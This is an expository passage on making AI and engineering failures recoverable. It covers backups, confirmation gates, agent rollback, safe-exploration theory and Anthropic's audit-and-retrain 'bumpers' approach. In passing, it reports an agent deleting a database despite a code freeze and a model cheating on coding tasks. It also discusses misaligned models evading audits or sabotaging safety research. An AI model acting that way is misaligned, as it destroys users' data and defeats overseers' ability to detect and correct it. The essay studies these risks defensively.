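Testing can't show that a very rare irreversible failure is rare enough, but engineers can often change the consequences of an error. The archive agent's worst failure is permanent only because it destroys the sole copy. If the company keeps a second copy where the agent can't reach it, the staff can recover from the same error in an afternoon.

### Five ways to turn a loss into a repair

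In a safe shutdown, a system that detects a fault stops before it does harm. This suits an archive agent, which can stop at any moment, better than a car on a motorway, which first has to slow down and get out of the traffic.

Backups help only if the failure that destroys the original can't also destroy them. If an agent's account can delete both a database and its backups, a single failure could erase every copy.

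Delaying execution gives people time to notice a mistake. For example, a storage system can hide a deleted file at once but erase it only two weeks later. If staff take two days on average to notice, as in the earlier backup example, extending the delay from 7 days to 14 cuts the share of mistakes they miss from 3% to about 0.1%. The delay requires extra storage, and a company may also keep personal data that a customer has asked it to erase.

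A confirmation step requires a person to approve a permanent action before the agent takes it. Pan and colleagues recommend listing the actions that need confirmation, then enforcing the list through permissions and checks that the agent cannot waive. An instruction alone is not enough, since Replit's agent deleted a database despite a code freeze.

Staged release limits how many copies run a new version before anyone knows how it behaves. Suppose an update makes each agent destroy its archive once per 1,000 hours on average. If the company gives the update to all 1,000 agents, they will destroy about 155 archives in the first week. If only ten agents run it that week, they will destroy one or two on average, and the company has an 81% chance of seeing at least one loss before it updates the rest. If the fault occurs only once per million hours, the same trial has a 0.2% chance of revealing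 it.

### Coverage and the mean time to unsafe failure

Coverage is the fraction of dangerous faults that a safeguard turns into a safe or recoverable outcome. Engineers can estimate it without waiting for accidents by deliberately causing faults and counting how many the safeguard handles. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the faults they think to test match the ones that happen in practice.

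The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Embedded Digital System Reliability and Safety Analyses* uses a three-state model to show how coverage affects safety. A single computer, which nobody repairs, has faults at a constant rate λ. It detects a fraction C of them and stops safely, and the rest cause an unsafe failure. The chance that it is still running at time t, and the chance that it has not failed unsafely, are

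R(t) = e^(−λt)

S(t) = C + (1 − C)e^(−λt)

A system that averages one fault per 1,000 days has a 90.5% chance of finishing a 100-day mission. Raising its coverage from 90% to 99.9% cuts the chance of an unsafe failure from 0.95% to 0.0095% but leaves the chance of finishing unchanged, so an engineer who looked only at reliability figures would not see the improvement.

Adding spare computers doesn't make up for incomplete coverage, and can make a system more likely to fail. In another of the Commission's examples, with 90% coverage, adding a fourth computer to a group of three raises the chance of system failure from 0.30% to 0.40%. This happens because an uncovered fault in any one computer brings down the whole system, and four computers have more faults than three.

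DeLong, Smith and Johnson (2005), in *Dependability metrics to assess safety-critical systems*, proposed two summary figures for such systems. Steady-state safety is the value S(t) approaches over time, which is C in the model above. The mean time to unsafe failure (MTTUF) is the average time a system operates safely before a failure leaves it in an unsafe state. They found that assuming constant coverage gave conservative lower bounds for both figures, whether the failure rate rose, fell or stayed constant.

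Steady-state safety describes a system that stays off after a safe stop. If staff restart it each time, every restart gives it another chance to fail unsafely, so its steady-state safety is zero. The MTTUF, by contrast, is most useful when staff do restart the system, because without restarts it is infinite, like the ordinary mean time to dangerous failure discussed earlier. With restarts, a system makes C/(1 − C) safe stops on average before its first unsafe failure, so

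MTTUF = MTTF/(1 − C) + [C/(1 − C)] × MTTR

This is the archive formula with the failures split by coverage. With an MTTF of 1,000 hours and 99% coverage, the system runs for an average of 100,000 hours before it fails unsafely. Coverage of 99.9% would extend that to a million hours. Engineers would have to make faults ten times rarer to get the same result through prevention.

González, Chávez-Fuentes and Gray (2008), in *Towards a Metric for the Assessment of Safety Critical Control Systems*, object that such metrics consider only how the components are connected. An aircraft's control loop can become unstable even when every component works as intended, and they would count that as an unsafe failure. The objection applies strongly to AI agents. An agent's servers, software and network may all work correctly while it carries out a destructive plan, and hardware fault testing would not measure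 how often the safeguards stop it.

### A fleet that makes 400 destructive errors a year

Suppose a company's agents mistakenly attempt 400 destructive actions a year. A confirmation step stops 99% of them, which leaves four. Backups restore the data in 95% of those cases, so the company permanently loses data once every five years on average.

Now suppose that one uncaught error in five also destroys the backup. Of the four uncaught errors a year, an average of 0.8 a year are then permanent. The backups fail in 5% of the other 3.2, which adds 0.16, for a total of 0.96 permanent losses a year. The chance of at least one permanent loss in a year rises from 18% to 62%.

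| Permanent losses per year | Backups out of reach | One error in five destroys the backup |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation stops 99%, backups restore 95% | 0.2 | 0.96 |
| Confirmation stops 99%, backups restore 99.9% | 0.004 | 0.80 |
| Confirmation stops 90%, backups restore 95% | 2 | 9.6 |

Better backup software makes a fiftyfold difference when agents can't reach the backups (left-hand column) but little difference when they can (right-hand column). A company whose agents can reach its backups should therefore move them out of reach before improving the software.

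Even 0.2 losses a year is about 200 times more than the earlier limit of a 1% chance over ten years, which allows about 0.001 a year. The calculation also assumes that the backups work as well on errors that get past the reviewer as on other errors. They may not, because an error that looks harmless enough to approve may also go unnoticed until the good backups have expired.

### Self-driving cars that stop and cars that keep going

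A safeguard that stops a system makes it less available, so engineers must decide how readily it should act. *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs for a car that drives itself on motorways without supervision. In the models, every car ends in one of two absorbing states. The safe state is a controlled stop, and the unsafe state is a loss of control or another hazardous outcome.

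The designs differ mainly in how they respond to a first fault:

- Triple modular redundancy has three computers that each drive the car and vote on what to do. It continues after losing one.
- The channel-wise design has a main driving system, a monitor and a fallback. It starts an emergency stop after any single failure.
- The layer-wise design has a main layer and a safety layer, each with its own checker. It keeps driving if the safety layer fails.
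- AD-EYE has one channel that drives and another that sets limits and takes over if the first breaks them. It is less quick to stop than the channel-wise design.

Drago and colleagues assumed that each complex component fails once per 100,000 hours on average, that 30% of failed components send wrong commands instead of going silent, and that a last-resort emergency stop works 85% of the time. Voting gave the longest mean time to failure, as long as the three computers seldom disagreed when working properly. The layer-wise design came next, and the two more cautious designs stopped sooner.

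The safest design depended on the time period considered. Over the first 35,000 hours, the layer-wise design had the lowest chance of an unsafe ending. Over unlimited time, AD-EYE had the lowest chance, and the layer-wise design was only about as safe as the voting design. Cars that keep driving with broken parts have less protection when a second failure eventually occurs.

For choosing a car, the first result matters more. At two hours of driving a day, 35,000 hours is 48 years, so hardly any car will last long enough for its steady-state safety to matter. The mean time to data loss had the same weakness. The numbers are rough, and less trustworthy than the rankings, because the failure rates are preliminary estimates, the models leave out repair, and nobody has checked them against real vehicles.

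False stops can also be dangerous, so a shutdown protects people only if stopping is much safer than carrying on. The least safe option was the voting design with computers that often disagreed, once per 10,000 hours, when nothing was broken. Without a majority, the car makes its last-resort stop, which fails 15% of the time. Disagreement alone therefore causes 1.5 unsafe outcomes per 100,000 hours, which is higher than the entire failure rate of one of the computers.

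### Undo for AI agents

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early paper on undo for language-model agents, proposed letting an agent act first and having a person review the outcome, because people find it easier to check a result than a plan or a piece of code. It included two protections. The first was undo. For instance, if an email service can't restore deleted messages, the agent's software can save a copy of a message before deleting it. The second was damage confinement, for actions that nobody can undo. For example, a user might let an agent read emails but not send them.

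An undo command isn't enough to make an action reversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its user must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed version. They sort tools into five classes:

- no effect
- restorable
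- compensable at a known and limited cost
- hard to recover
- irreversible

Their draft registry covers 536 tools that agents use and puts 62% in the first class and 21% in the last. These labels are uncertain. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI help, only 75 matched the draft, and most of the others moved towards "irreversible".

Restoring a file, like rolling back a database, can destroy later work. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, and a colleague then edited it too. When the software restored the copy the agent had started from, it erased the colleague's changes every time. Merging the versions kept the colleague's changes when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the software left the file alone for a person to sort out. Restoring the old copy would count as a perfect recovery on a test that checks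 only whether the file matches its original state.

Databases have long used a method called a saga for multi-step work. Each step has a compensating action, such as cancelling a booking, and if a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that adapt the idea to language models. SagaLLM writes the compensating actions when it plans the work. STRATUS has a separate undo agent that keeps a list of executed actions and reverses a group of them according to a measure of how severe the problem has become.

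Recent systems have produced clear gains in tests.

| System | Test | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRewind | 82 long engineering tasks | 62.2% succeeded | 87.8% succeeded |
| AgentRewind | 50 runs that were already stuck | 8% recovered | 30% recovered |
| Atomix | Customer-service tasks with injected faults | 0–7% succeeded cleanly, using other methods | 57% succeeded cleanly |

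*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's memory and files together at each step. An agent that gets stuck can return to an earlier point of its choice and keep a short note of what went wrong. In one task, an agent ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote six test files that it was supposed to preserve. Without rewind, it tried to recreate them and got the contents wrong, but with rewind it restored the originals and kept its earlier repairs to the software.

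Restoring the agent's memory and restoring its files both matter. An agent whose memory is rewound without its files acts on outdated information about them. When the researchers tested this, success fell to 43.9%, below the 62.2% for agents that never rewound.

The tests made recovery easier than it often is in practice. After each failed attempt, a checking program immediately reported which requirement the agent had missed. Outside a benchmark, finding the mistake is often the slow part of recovery. The rollback itself is fast, with a median of 4.17 milliseconds over 15 trials in *Cordon* (2026).

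*Atomix* (2026) addresses faults in which an action takes effect but the agent never receives the confirmation. If the agent tries again, it may issue a refund twice. Atomix retries failed calls, compensates for unwanted effects and removes duplicates, and a run counts as clean only if no unwanted effects remain. Each result comes from 30 tasks, so the 57% has a standard error of about 9 points, but the gap between 57% and 7% is far too large to be due to chance.

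These systems can restore only what they control. AgentRewind covers the files in the agent's workspace, not network requests or calls to outside services. *Revisable by Design* (2026) makes the same distinction in general terms. People can always roll back an agent's context, which is just data, but can roll back the outside world only in part, depending on what the agent did there.

Rollback can cause new permanent failures. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes attacks in which restoring an agent's saved state makes it repeat an action that has already taken effect, or gives it back a permission that was meant to lapse. For example, an agent restored to a state saved before a bank transfer may send the transfer again. One defence is to keep a separate record of irreversible actions that rollback does not erase.

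The survey's main criticism is that researchers study rollback mechanisms but almost never measure how well they work. It recommends deliberately corrupting an agent's data, then recording how often recovery succeeds, how much work is lost and what resources recovery uses. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) finds that current production software falls further short on rollback than on any other part of the paper's design. Rollback is hardest when several agents act at once, because undoing one agent's step may break what another has built on it.

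### Agents that estimate what they can undo

Another approach is to have the agent avoid irreversible actions. In *Leave no Trace* (2017), Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues trained two robot-control programs together, one to do a task and one to return the robot to its starting position. Before each action, the system estimates whether the second program could still return the robot after it. If not, the system abandons the attempt and returns the robot to the start.

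In 2021, Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues found an easier way to estimate whether a change can be undone. They trained a network to predict which of two observations came first. If the network can always tell, as with a whole vase and a broken one, the change is probably irreversible. If it can only guess, the agent can probably go back and forth.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues instead penalised an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. The comparison with doing nothing matters because an agent that tries to keep everything as it was at the start has a reason to stop other people's irreversible actions too, such as eating a meal.

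These methods come from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, mostly in simulations. It can break a simulated vase a thousand times without doing any harm, but a company can't let an agent destroy real archives to learn about deletion.

Developers of language models rely more on written guidance and training. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic writes that humanity need not get everything right in the transition to powerful AI but must avoid mistakes it can't recover from. It asks Claude to take special care before potentially destructive actions, when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile. OpenAI's system cards for its Codex coding models have included a test of whether the model avoids destroying a user's work. Scores on such tests are useful for comparing models, but they come from situations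 designed to provoke mistakes, so they don't give the number of destructive errors per year used in the fleet calculation.

### False stops, tired reviewers and overconfidence

Stopping an agent reduces the time it can work. If the archive agent had a shutdown device that triggered without cause once per 50 running hours, and each restart took two hours, its availability would fall from 99.6% to 95.8%.

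That may still be worthwhile. If a false stop costs $100 and losing the archive costs $1 million, it pays to stop whenever the chance of a real danger is above 1 in 10,000. A well-designed safeguard could then be wrong almost every time it acts, but people who see this will be tempted to switch it off.

Rejecting an agent's actions can also leave it unable to finish its task. Zhuang and colleagues tested an AI safety reviewer that blocked any step it classified as unsafe. This markedly lowered task success when the agent was GPT-5.4, but made little difference with a smaller version of the model.

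Another problem with confirmation is the number of requests. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs in which the agents faced no attack and found that their gate would have asked for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Of the 770 runs that had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request.

If the fleet in the earlier example does a million tasks a year at that rate, its reviewers will see about 1.6 million requests, of which 400, or one in 3,900, are destructive errors. At ten seconds per request, reviewing takes about 4,400 hours a year, and nearly all of it is clicking "approve", so anyone would start to skim. If the reviewers' catch rate slips from 99% to 90%, permanent losses rise tenfold, as the bottom row of the earlier table shows.

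Asking only about high-severity actions would have cut the requests to 1,087, but it would have caught the harmful action in just 9 of 29 attacks, compared with 29 of 29 for the full gate. Eleven of the full gate's 29 catches depend on treating a web visit as a possible leak of private data. Saving a copy of each file first, so that the agent didn't need to ask, removed only one request from the runs without attacks. All the runs used one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the counts for current agents could be quite different.

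People may also take more risks when they believe they can undo the results. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers respond to compulsory safety equipment by driving less carefully, though later research mostly found a smaller effect than he did. In the fleet example, out-of-reach backups cut permanent losses from 4 a year to 0.2, so the number of errors would have to grow 20-fold to cancel the benefit. If one error in five also destroyed the backup, a fourfold increase would be enough. The danger is greatest when people overestimate how reliable a backup is, which is likely if nobody has ever tried to restore from it.

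### Paying to keep a choice open

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out when it is worth giving something up to avoid an irreversible step. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area whose future value is unknown. If the developer waits, the land is still there if it proves precious, and the developer can build later if it proves ordinary. The chance to decide with better information is valuable even to someone who doesn't mind risk, and a simple comparison of building now with never building leaves that value out.

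Suppose a company must decide whether to publish a model's weights now or keep the model on its own servers for a year. Publishing now brings $5 million of benefits in the first year. After that, there is an 80% chance that the model is harmless and brings another $20 million, and a 20% chance that criminals use it to do $60 million of damage. A year of monitored use on the company's servers would show whether the model is harmless.

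| Choice | Harmless (80%) | Dangerous (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Publish now | $25 million | −$55 million | $9 million |
| Wait, then publish whatever happens | $20 million | −$60 million | $4 million |
| Wait, then publish only if harmless | $20 million | 0 | $16 million |

A company that considered only publishing now or never publishing would publish now. Waiting is better than either, because the information is worth $12 million (the difference between the last two rows) and the delay costs only $5 million.

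The advantage of waiting depends on learning something in the meantime. If a year of use would reveal a dangerous model with probability q, and would never raise a false alarm, waiting is worth $(4 + 12q) million. That exceeds $9 million only if q is above about 42%. Similarly, a confirmation step is worth nothing if the reviewer knows no more than the agent does and approves every request.

No one knows how to recall published weights, but if the company could do so after a year, before any damage, the conflict would disappear. It could publish now, collect the first $5 million and withdraw the model if it proved dangerous. The expected value would be $21 million, which is $5 million more than waiting, so the company should pay at most $5 million for the ability to recall the weights.

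Waiting isn't always the better choice, because it can be irreversible too. If the first-year benefit were $15 million instead of $5 million, publishing now would be worth $19 million, while waiting would still be worth $16 million. And if that benefit is treatment for patients who will die within the year, the company can't make up for the delay by publishing later.

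## Relying on correction after deployment

Because waiting has drawbacks, developers often release a model before they know how it will behave, then monitor it and retrain it when something goes wrong. This is a sensible way to run a customer-service agent that sometimes refunds the wrong amount, but it doesn't help when a single failure does irreversible harm. Developers therefore need to know which failures they can recover from.

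### Christiano's low-stakes setting

Paul Christiano, who studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it matters. A situation is not low-stakes if the system could quickly corrupt its own training or take resources from people. If it tries to do either, retraining has to change its behaviour before anything irreversible happens.

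Developers in this setting don't have to anticipate every unusual input. If users start asking for something new, the model may handle it badly for a while, but the mistakes do little harm and the developers can train it on those requests. Christiano wanted to separate choosing a good training objective from preventing catastrophes, so that researchers could work on the objective alone.

He makes the idea precise for a system that makes T decisions, using two other quantities:

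- ρ, the most damage that one decision can do, assuming that the system behaves as intended ever after
- k, the retraining delay, counted in decisions, so that by decision t + k the developers can have trained the system on everything up to decision t

The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a model that behaves as intended throughout, below a constant times

ρk√T

Because ρ is defined assuming good decisions afterwards, it measures only the damage those decisions can't avoid. If an agent deletes a file that staff can restore for $10, the damage is $10, but if it deletes the only copy, the damage is the file's value. Backups and rollback tools therefore make a setting lower-stakes by reducing ρ.

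The square root comes from online learning, the study of systems that learn while they work. If a learner's mistakes become rarer, its total loss can grow more slowly than the number of decisions it makes. Making four times as many decisions doubles the bound on total loss, so the bound on average loss per decision, ρk/√T, halves.

Suppose an agent can lose at most $10 per decision, retraining takes 1,000 decisions, and the constant is 1.

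| Decisions | Worst possible loss (ρT) | Loss the bound allows (ρk√T) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |
| 1 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| 100 million | $1 billion | $100 million |
| 10 billion | $100 billion | $1 billion |

The bound is uninformative for the first k² decisions (a million here) because it allows at least as much loss as the agent could cause. After 10 billion decisions, it guarantees an average loss of at most 10 cents.

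The bound also guarantees nothing when one decision can destroy everything at stake. ρ is then the total value, and ρk√T is at least that large from the first decision onwards, so a system could meet the bound and still lose everything. Christiano considers the bound meaningful only when ρk, the damage possible before retraining takes effect, is small compared with the total at stake.

Developers can use that comparison as a practical test. In the example, ρk is $10,000, which most companies could absorb. But k measures the delay in decisions rather than days, so it grows with the size of the fleet. If the company runs 1,000 copies and retraining takes just as long, k rises to a million and ρk to $10 million. An agent that can delete an irreplaceable archive could do so in a single decision, and retraining it quickly would not bring the archive back.

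### Convex losses and gradual harm

The √T bound is a theorem only for convex losses. With a convex loss, a graph of the error against the model's parameters is bowl-shaped, so moving downhill always leads towards the best setting. Neural networks don't have convex losses, but Christiano argues informally that a similar bound should hold for them if the comparison is with the best model that training can find. He says he would revise this view if experiments contradicted it.

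He also starts by assuming a perfect objective, which would require calculating the true value of each decision. He accepts that nobody can do this, since some consequences take years to appear.

Low stakes do not guarantee a good outcome. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in small steps over thousands of days. AI could still cause a disaster there if people didn't understand what each step was doing. Suppose an AI system that helps to run a government takes over 0.1% of the remaining human decisions each day. No single day would look alarming, but after 1,000 days people would make only about 37% of the decisions they made at the start. Retraining would correct this only if the training objective penalized each small transfer.

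Some formal arguments for safety also depend on low stakes. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) argues for trusting a model trained through debate, in which copies of a model argue and a human judges. The argument applies only where it takes many bad actions to cause an unacceptable outcome. When the stakes are high, developers can't count on continued training to keep the error rate steady, so a model that had only pretended to be aligned could change its behaviour after release. One suggestion is to apply similar training methods to the actions a model is considering, before it takes them.

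### Two unlabelled doors

A learner stands in front of two identical doors. One leads to a room that pays $1 a day forever, and the other to a room that pays nothing. Either door locks permanently once the learner has gone through. Staying outside also pays nothing.

Suppose the learner picks the left door with probability p and will live for T more days. If the left door is the good one, its expected loss compared with the best choice is (1 − p)T dollars. If the right door is the good one, the expected loss is pT. These losses add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. That is $500 over 1,000 days and $500,000 over a million. No learning method can guarantee a smaller expected loss, because the learner has no way to tell the doors apart before choosing. If the doors opened from both sides, the learner could reverse a wrong choice after a day or so, and its average daily loss would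 shrink towards zero as T grew.

The room that gives no reward is a trap. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that makes the learner's regret grow in proportion to time once the learner enters it. Regret is how much less reward the learner gets than the best policy would have. A trap is an absorbing state, or a group of states with no way out, that gives the learner less reward than it could have had.

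Most theorems about learning avoid the problem. Some assume that the learner can get from any state to any other, and some that the environment resets after each attempt, as a simulation does. Others measure only how well the learner acts from its current state. By that measure, a learner locked in the empty room gets a perfect score, because nothing it does there makes any difference.

These assumptions encourage learners to try everything. Kosoy points out that algorithms that explore at random eventually enter every trap they encounter. If a learner keeps taking random actions at a steady rate, its chance of survival falls towards zero, as it does with any constant failure rate.

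More sophisticated exploration doesn't remove the danger. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that are certain to approach the best performance possible from their current position in any computable environment. Such an agent must keep testing whether some neglected action is better. They proved that, with probability 1, any event, including the agent's own destruction, will then either happen or become permanently out of the agent's reach. The proof assumes that the environment offers no way to earn close to the maximum reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring.

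A learner can escape the two-door result only with information from somewhere other than its own trials.

### Asking a mentor

The most direct way to learn which actions are safe is from someone who already knows. In Kosoy's model, a learner can hand any decision to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. The learner keeps a list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the advisor behaves. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis the learner still considers plausible, and otherwise it delegates.

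Her theorem assumes a finite number of states, actions and hypotheses, and that one of the hypotheses is true. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have some small chance of taking the best long-term action in every state. If the learner plans about H steps ahead, its total loss then grows as H^(3/4) and the number of delegations as H^(1/4). Ignoring constants, a horizon of a million steps gives an average loss of about 3% per step and about 32 delegations. The learner can also end up performing better than an advisor that only occasionally takes the best action.

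With 100 hypotheses, however, the worst-case bound on the loss includes a constant factor of at least 1,000, so it guarantees nothing until the horizon exceeds about a trillion steps.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, dropped the list of hypotheses and made survival the only goal. In their model, each decision has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these chances is the probability of surviving all T decisions. They want the gap between the mentor's survival probability and the learner's to shrink to zero as T grows. A low average risk per decision would not be enough, because small risks add up over many decisions.

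They first proved that this is impossible in general. If the learner asks about a shrinking share of its decisions, then in some environments it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. Suppose inputs come in 10,000 equally common kinds, and knowing the right action for one kind doesn't help with the others. A learner that makes a million decisions but asks about only 1,000 kinds has to guess 900,000 times, and it gets about half of those guesses wrong. If each wrong guess has a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the learner has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding one.

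Two further assumptions make the problem solvable. The first is that advice carries over to similar cases, so copying what the mentor did in a nearby situation adds risk at most proportional to the distance between the two situations. The second is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary learner could learn if mistakes were harmless. For some classes, the inputs must also be spread out rather than concentrated on a few hard cases. Under these conditions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose survival probability approaches the mentor's while the share of decisions on which it asks for help falls to zero.

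A year later, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to learners that also have to earn rewards, in environments with traps, no resets and infinitely many states. The learner follows an ordinary learning algorithm in familiar situations, which keeps mistakes rare, and asks the mentor in unfamiliar ones, which limits the harm from each mistake. If a single number describes each situation and we again leave out constants and logarithms, a million decisions involve about 32 mistakes. Each adds at most a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, so the total is at most about 3%.

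The bound on questions rises quickly as situations become more complicated. With n numbers describing each situation, it grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

| Numbers describing a situation | Share of a million decisions that go to the mentor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

Describing a language model's inputs would take far more than 100 numbers, so this theorem does not guarantee useful independence within any realistic number of decisions. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody has. They suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

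All these guarantees compare the learner with its mentor, so a careless mentor produces a careless learner. The 2024 paper suggests that it may be better not to build an application if it has no mentor who is almost always safe. A reviewer who approves an agent's proposals may fail to recognise a dangerous plan, whereas the mentor here only has to avoid dangerous actions when choosing for itself.

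### Exploring only where return is possible

A learner without a mentor can restrict itself to states it can return from. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call a plan δ-safe if the learner can return to its starting state with probability at least δ whenever someone recalls it. They compare this to a skier who avoids valleys that have no lift.

The learner needs a single return plan that works despite its uncertainty. Suppose a robot has two maps of a distant valley and thinks they are equally likely to be correct. One shows the way home on the upper path and the other shows it on the lower path, and the wrong choice leaves the robot stranded. The robot can be certain that a way home exists and still be unsafe in the valley, because it doesn't know which path to take.

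Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether a δ-safe plan exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Their practical method averages the possible maps and subtracts a penalty wherever the robot is unsure what a move will do. The method never overestimates the chance of return, so every plan it accepts is δ-safe, but it also rejects some safe plans. In simulations, including exploration of Martian terrain, it explored better than standard methods, which tended to get stuck.

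The guarantee depends on the robot's initial beliefs. If they assign zero probability to a cliff that exists, the calculation will not include it. The robot also restores only what its model describes, so a robot that crushes a rare plant and then returns to base counts as safe if the model leaves out plants. δ applies to one expedition, so total risk grows with the number of expeditions, as it does under NASA's per-mission limits.

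### Assuming the worst about untested actions

Pessimism is a more general form of caution, in which the learner treats an untested action as harmful until it has good evidence otherwise. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that keeps its most probable models of the world, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result among those models. It hands the decision to a mentor if the mentor might do much better or if every plan could earn no reward.

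The agent's designers don't need to describe the catastrophe they want to avoid. For any event that has never happened, the agent's beliefs include a model that matches the real world until that event and then gives zero reward forever. No observation can rule this model out before the event happens. If β is high enough for the agent to keep this model, the worst-case value of causing the event is zero, and the agent will choose something else or ask the mentor.

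Cohen and Hutter proved that the chance that the agent itself ever causes the event for the first time is at most

(1 − β)/(cw)

where w is the agent's initial belief in the true model of the world, and c is its belief in the "then pays nothing" version relative to the true one. In the long run, the agent also performs at least as well as its mentor and almost never asks for help. The theorem assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, that real rewards never fall to zero, and that a computer could detect the event within set limits on time and memory.

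Strong protection requires extreme pessimism. If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, keeping the risk below 1% requires the agent to plan for the worst case among models that hold all but 1 in 100 billion of its belief. Letting the mentor act for a long time first would help, because the agent would then start with much more confidence in the true model. But the calculations are intractable for any rich set of models, and the theorem doesn't cover how long the agent takes to match its mentor.

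In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) replace the mentor with an option to do nothing, which always earns zero. Acting can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. They assume that acting is beneficial in the most familiar situation and that results change gradually as situations become less familiar. Their algorithm acts only within a certain distance of the familiar and stops wherever the evidence shows that acting does harm. Its average loss tends to zero if inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee this if every input is very unfamiliar.

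The distance limit grows slowly with the number of decisions. For a million decisions it is about 14, so if results worsen by at most 1 per unit of distance, one mistake loses at most roughly as much as 14 of the best decisions gain, and the learner can make that up later. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any error in their model stops being catastrophic over a long enough period, which isn't true of a trap. Their approach also needs a safe way to do nothing, which a car on a motorway doesn't have.

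### Anthropic's bumpers

None of these theorems applies to large language models as companies train them today, so developers rely on less formal methods. Sam Bowman's essay *Putting up Bumpers* (Anthropic, 2025) proposes that companies focus on catching and fixing misaligned models, because they are unlikely to learn in time how to guarantee alignment.

Developers would train a model and audit it with many largely independent methods, such as examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they saw a warning sign, they would look for its cause, go back to an earlier stage of training, change something and try again. Once the model showed no more warning signs, they would release it gradually and keep monitoring it, ready to repeat the process if new ones appeared. Anthropic gives a small example from Claude 3.7. Tests of partly trained versions showed the model cheating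 on coding tasks, and changes to its training partly fixed this.

The plan depends on the hypothesis that if an early human-level system is misaligned enough to cause unrecoverable harm, some known technique could reveal the misalignment before the harm occurs. Bowman thinks half a dozen good checks should be enough, because a model would have to evade all of them at once.

Repeated attempts weaken that assurance, as he acknowledges, because each one gives a misaligned model another chance to pass. Suppose each of six checks misses 30% of misaligned models, and aligned models always pass. If the checks are independent, about 0.07% of misaligned models pass all six. But perhaps 5% of misaligned models have some trait that lets them pass every check. The table shows the chance that the first model to pass is misaligned.

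| | Half of attempts produce an aligned model | One attempt in 100 does |
|---|---|---|
| Six independent checks | 0.07% | 6.7% |
| 5% of misaligned models evade every check | 4.8% | 83% |

The same checks can be excellent or nearly worthless, depending on how hard alignment is and whether the checks share a weakness, and developers don't know either of these things. Anthropic recommends asking researchers to build misaligned models that can get past the whole set of checks. A model that got past them would expose a weakness, but failing to build one would be only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

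Before release, the loop is close to Christiano's low-stakes setting. Developers lose only time and computing power from a failed audit, provided that the model can't do damage during testing. After release, monitors have to notice a problem before the harm becomes permanent. If they take six hours on average, with exponentially distributed delays, they will be too late for about 2% of harms that take a day to become irreversible and 85% of those that take an hour.

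Because the loop is designed to detect misalignment, it also leaves out irreversible failures with other causes. A well-intentioned agent can misread an instruction and delete the only copy of an archive, a criminal can misuse a model that behaves as its developers intended, and a thief can copy a model's weights. Restoring an earlier version of the model doesn't undo any of this harm.

Bowman limits the proposal to systems at about the level of human experts. He expects existing alignment methods to work less well on systems that reason far better than people, and such systems might evade the checks in ways no human tester would think of. He hopes that by the time they exist, trustworthy human-level systems will be doing much of the safety research. If one of those human-level systems had passed its checks while misaligned, it could sabotage that research without anyone noticing in time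 to go back.

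## Judging whether a loss of control to AI could be reversed

A loss of control over AI would be recoverable if people could later regain control. Nobody has seen such a loss on a large scale, so classifying one requires judging what people could still do afterwards and whether the AI systems would let them.

### Extinction, collapse and recovery

Ord's definition of existential risk, given earlier, covers both extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes a definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that covers the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. If AI replaced humanity, that would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, but by Bostrom's it might depend on whether the AI systems went on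 to build a future worth having.

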